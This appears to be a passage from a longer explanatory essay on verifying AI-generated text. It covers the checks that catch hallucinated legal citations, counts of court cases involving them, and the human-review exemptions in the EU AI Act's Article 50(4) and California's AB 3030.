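In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) matches common mistakes with the checks that find them. She writes for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs the court database CourtListener.

| Mistake | What finds it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looking up the citation |
| The case exists but does not support the point | Reading the case |
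| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a ruling |
| The brief concedes too much or drops a good argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

The best-known mistake, citing a case that does not exist, is the easiest to find, because software can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flag those it cannot match. This check does not show whether a real case supports the argument. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on rulings that courts had set aside or made unnecessary concessions. A lawyer who only checks that the cited cases exist would miss these errors.

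Specialized research tools reduce the risk but do not remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools are now old, and the rates have probably fallen.

### What lawyers have to verify

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies existing rules of professional conduct to generative AI. It says that a lawyer's duty of competence includes verifying a model's output, with the appropriate amount of verification depending on the tool and the task. Lawyers must review the analysis and citations in anything they submit to a court and correct any errors, including misleading arguments. This requirement covers all four mistakes in the table. The opinion is advisory, since state courts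 and their disciplinary bodies enforce the binding rules.

Opinion 512 allows lighter checking for some work. If a lawyer has compared a tool's summaries with a sample of contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer may not have to read every contract in the full set. This saves a lot of time, but a small sample can easily miss rare errors. If a lawyer checks 20 summaries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate a sample of 20 would contain no errors about one time in twenty.

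Florida has adopted a more specific rule, quoted by UNC Law Library, under which filings must verify that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer who signs this vouches for two particular checks, whereas a statement that a human has reviewed the brief leaves unclear what the reviewer checked.

### Why the number of known cases is not a failure rate

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions about hallucinated material in April 2025. By November 23, 2026, he had found 2,334, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases in his database on October 10, according to Vaquill AI (2026). The American share is high partly because American court records are easy to search.

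Most of these cases provide little evidence about professional review. Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers and that most of the rest involve people representing themselves, who often have nobody else to check their work. The barrister Matthew Lee found a similar split in the United Kingdom. In Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), 64% of entries concern lawyers acting for themselves or people or companies without a lawyer, 18% concern lawyers or law firms acting for others, and the remaining 18% are mixed or unclear.

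The failure rate depends on how many documents written with AI lawyers have filed. If American and foreign lawyers together had filed 80,000 such documents, 800 cases would mean that one in 100 led to a known failure. If they had filed 800,000, it would be one in 1,000. Nobody knows the real number, but it is probably large. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work. Charlotin himself thinks there are not many cases, "all things considered".

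Even an accurate count of filings would not show what share of errors reviewers catch, because nobody records the errors that people fix before filing. Counts of newspaper corrections have the same limitation.

The number of known failures is uncertain too. A false citation enters Charlotin's database only if someone notices it, a court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision. But he also includes some cases in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed, and Lee warns that an entry in his list does not establish that anyone used AI. Newsroom America reports that another database, the firm Axis Intelligence's list of 48 supposedly documented AI incidents, included *State v. Smith* even though the lawyer had denied using AI and the court had not decided the question.

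Different methods also give different totals. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. This was a serious misuse of AI, but the problem was not an invented citation, so a list of false citations could reasonably omit it.

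Trends are somewhat more informative than totals. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He credits better models and tools for most of the decline, but part of it may disappear, because the counts for recent quarters will probably keep growing as he finds more cases. His database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, and only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be from earlier quarters.

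Even a real decline would not show that lawyers had become better reviewers. If models invent fewer cases, fewer reach the court even when lawyers check as they did before.

### The European labeling rule

Courts punish lawyers after they file a false citation, while Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act encourages review before publication by exempting reviewed text from a disclosure rule. An organization that uses AI to generate or alter text must disclose this if it publishes the text to inform people about matters of public interest, unless the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for the publication. The rule has applied since August 2, 2026.

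In its final guidelines of July 20, the European Commission (2026) gives examples of what the rule covers. It covers a listed company's report to investors and a newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council decision, but not a novel or a consultant's private advice to a client. It also covers text that an organization generated before August 2 but published later.

The guidelines require someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text deliberately and, at a minimum, to check its facts. Spell-checking, review by another AI system, and quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the content do not count. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off.

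That last condition addresses one of the problems Rosenbaum describes. His book appeared in the United States before the rule took effect, but a European publisher today could lose the exception if an AI program "fixed" quotations after the final edit. Even five rounds of editing might not be enough if nobody checked the facts.

A company that breaks Article 50(4) can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. The fine is for a missing label, not for a false statement, so a publisher complies if it checks an article properly but misses an error, or if it labels the article without checking it. Other laws may still apply to what the article says.

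### What a publisher has to show

A voluntary code of practice explains how organizations can show that they follow the rule. Six independent experts drafted it, and it appeared on June 10, 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate in early July, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). A list from the European Commission shows that 266 organizations had signed the code by November 18, including 219 that signed the section on deepfakes and published text. They include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Lithuanian news sites.

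The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) allows news organizations to rely on their existing editorial procedures. It requires other signatories to have a policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the people and procedures assigned to review. They do not have to document the review of individual texts.

A publisher could follow the code and have no record that anyone had checked the facts in a particular article. An authority looking into that article could ask for the policy and the name of the person responsible, but without records it might have to rely on what people remember. Signing the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the authority could still investigate a publisher that has signed, though organizations that have not signed may have to answer more questions.

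Requiring a record of every check would be expensive for small publishers, and a record of how a journalist confirmed a fact could identify a confidential source. Bontcheva and colleagues say that the commitment must not affect media freedom or the protection of sources. These are good reasons not to make newspapers publish their notes, but they justify less well a company's keeping no record at all when it reviews its own sustainability report.

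### California's rule for messages to patients

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, has a similar rule for medical messages. A clinic or hospital that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must say so and explain how to reach a human. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill (2024), the requirement does not apply to a message "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider".

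The law is about a page long and does not define "reviewed". It doesn't explicitly require the provider to open the patient's record, compare the message with it or spend a minimum amount of time. It sets no specific penalties, according to Mondaq's *California passes novel law governing generative AI in healthcare*. A physician who breaks it may face discipline from the state's medical board.

| Rule | What review changes | What counts as review | Evidence it asks for |
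|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(4) | No AI label needed | Examining the substance, including the facts | Under the code, a policy and a responsible person, but no record of each review |
| AB 3030 | No AI disclaimer or contact instructions needed | A licensed provider has "read and reviewed" the message | None specified |
| Opinion 512 | Nothing, since the duty always applies | Verification suited to the tool and the task | None specified |
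| Florida's filing rule | Nothing, since the duty always applies | Checking that authorities exist and are accurately cited | A statement that this is so |

Review and disclosure do not exclude each other. A clinic can label a reviewed message anyway, as the San Diego software did by default.

### Accountability and the limits of a signature

The main argument for these rules is that somebody has to be responsible for the text. Otherwise, a patient who received bad advice might have to work out whether the clinic, the software company or the developer of the model was at fault. A reviewer who is responsible for a text can also refuse to release it, and an organization that is responsible for it has a reason to give its reviewers enough time.

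How strong that reason is depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of discovery. Leaving aside conscience and professional pride, someone will check a text only if

cost of checking < p × q × L

Here p is the chance that the text contains an error the check would find, q the chance that someone else would discover it later, and L the loss to the reviewer if they did. Suppose 2% of a lawyer's briefs contain an invented case, and opponents discover half of them. With a loss of $1,000, like the fine that AFP describes, the right-hand side is $10, which justifies two minutes of checking at $300 an hour. If discovery would also cost the lawyer $100,000 in lost clients, more than three hours would be justified. These numbers are hypothetical, but damage to a lawyer's reputation probably matters much more than a small fine.

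The incentive is weaker where errors are rarely discovered. Opposing lawyers look for false citations, and a journalist can ask Kara Swisher what she said. But a patient usually cannot tell that a plausible answer is wrong, so q is low for the kind of messages AB 3030 covers.

The case against relying on these rules is that a signature does not show that the reviewer caught the errors. Physicians in Biro's test missed the errors in two thirds of the drafts that had planted ones, yet AB 3030 would not have required a disclaimer on those messages, because a physician had read them. Giving reviewers more responsibility does not necessarily help those who look carefully and still cannot see the error. When DeepMind offered its raters extra pay for accuracy, their overall accuracy did not rise significantly.

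Lifting the disclosure duty could also remove a protection against the errors that remain, because patients might question an odd instruction more readily if they knew that AI had drafted it. However, a label could make patients distrust sound advice. Experiments with patients would be needed to measure either effect.

Responsibility can also fall on someone with little control over the work. A physician who has a minute for each message, for example, did not choose that limit. The European rule is better here because a company can hold editorial responsibility, and the company decides how many texts its editors must review in a day.

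Reviewers can leave better evidence of their checks with little extra work. An editor who compares a quotation with its source already has the page open and can note the page number in a few seconds. Someone else can then check a random sample of the notes. This would have been practical for Rosenbaum's 400 citations, for Deloitte's references and for any legal brief. It would work less well for a doctor's message, where the most dangerous error may be a missing warning, which has no source to note.
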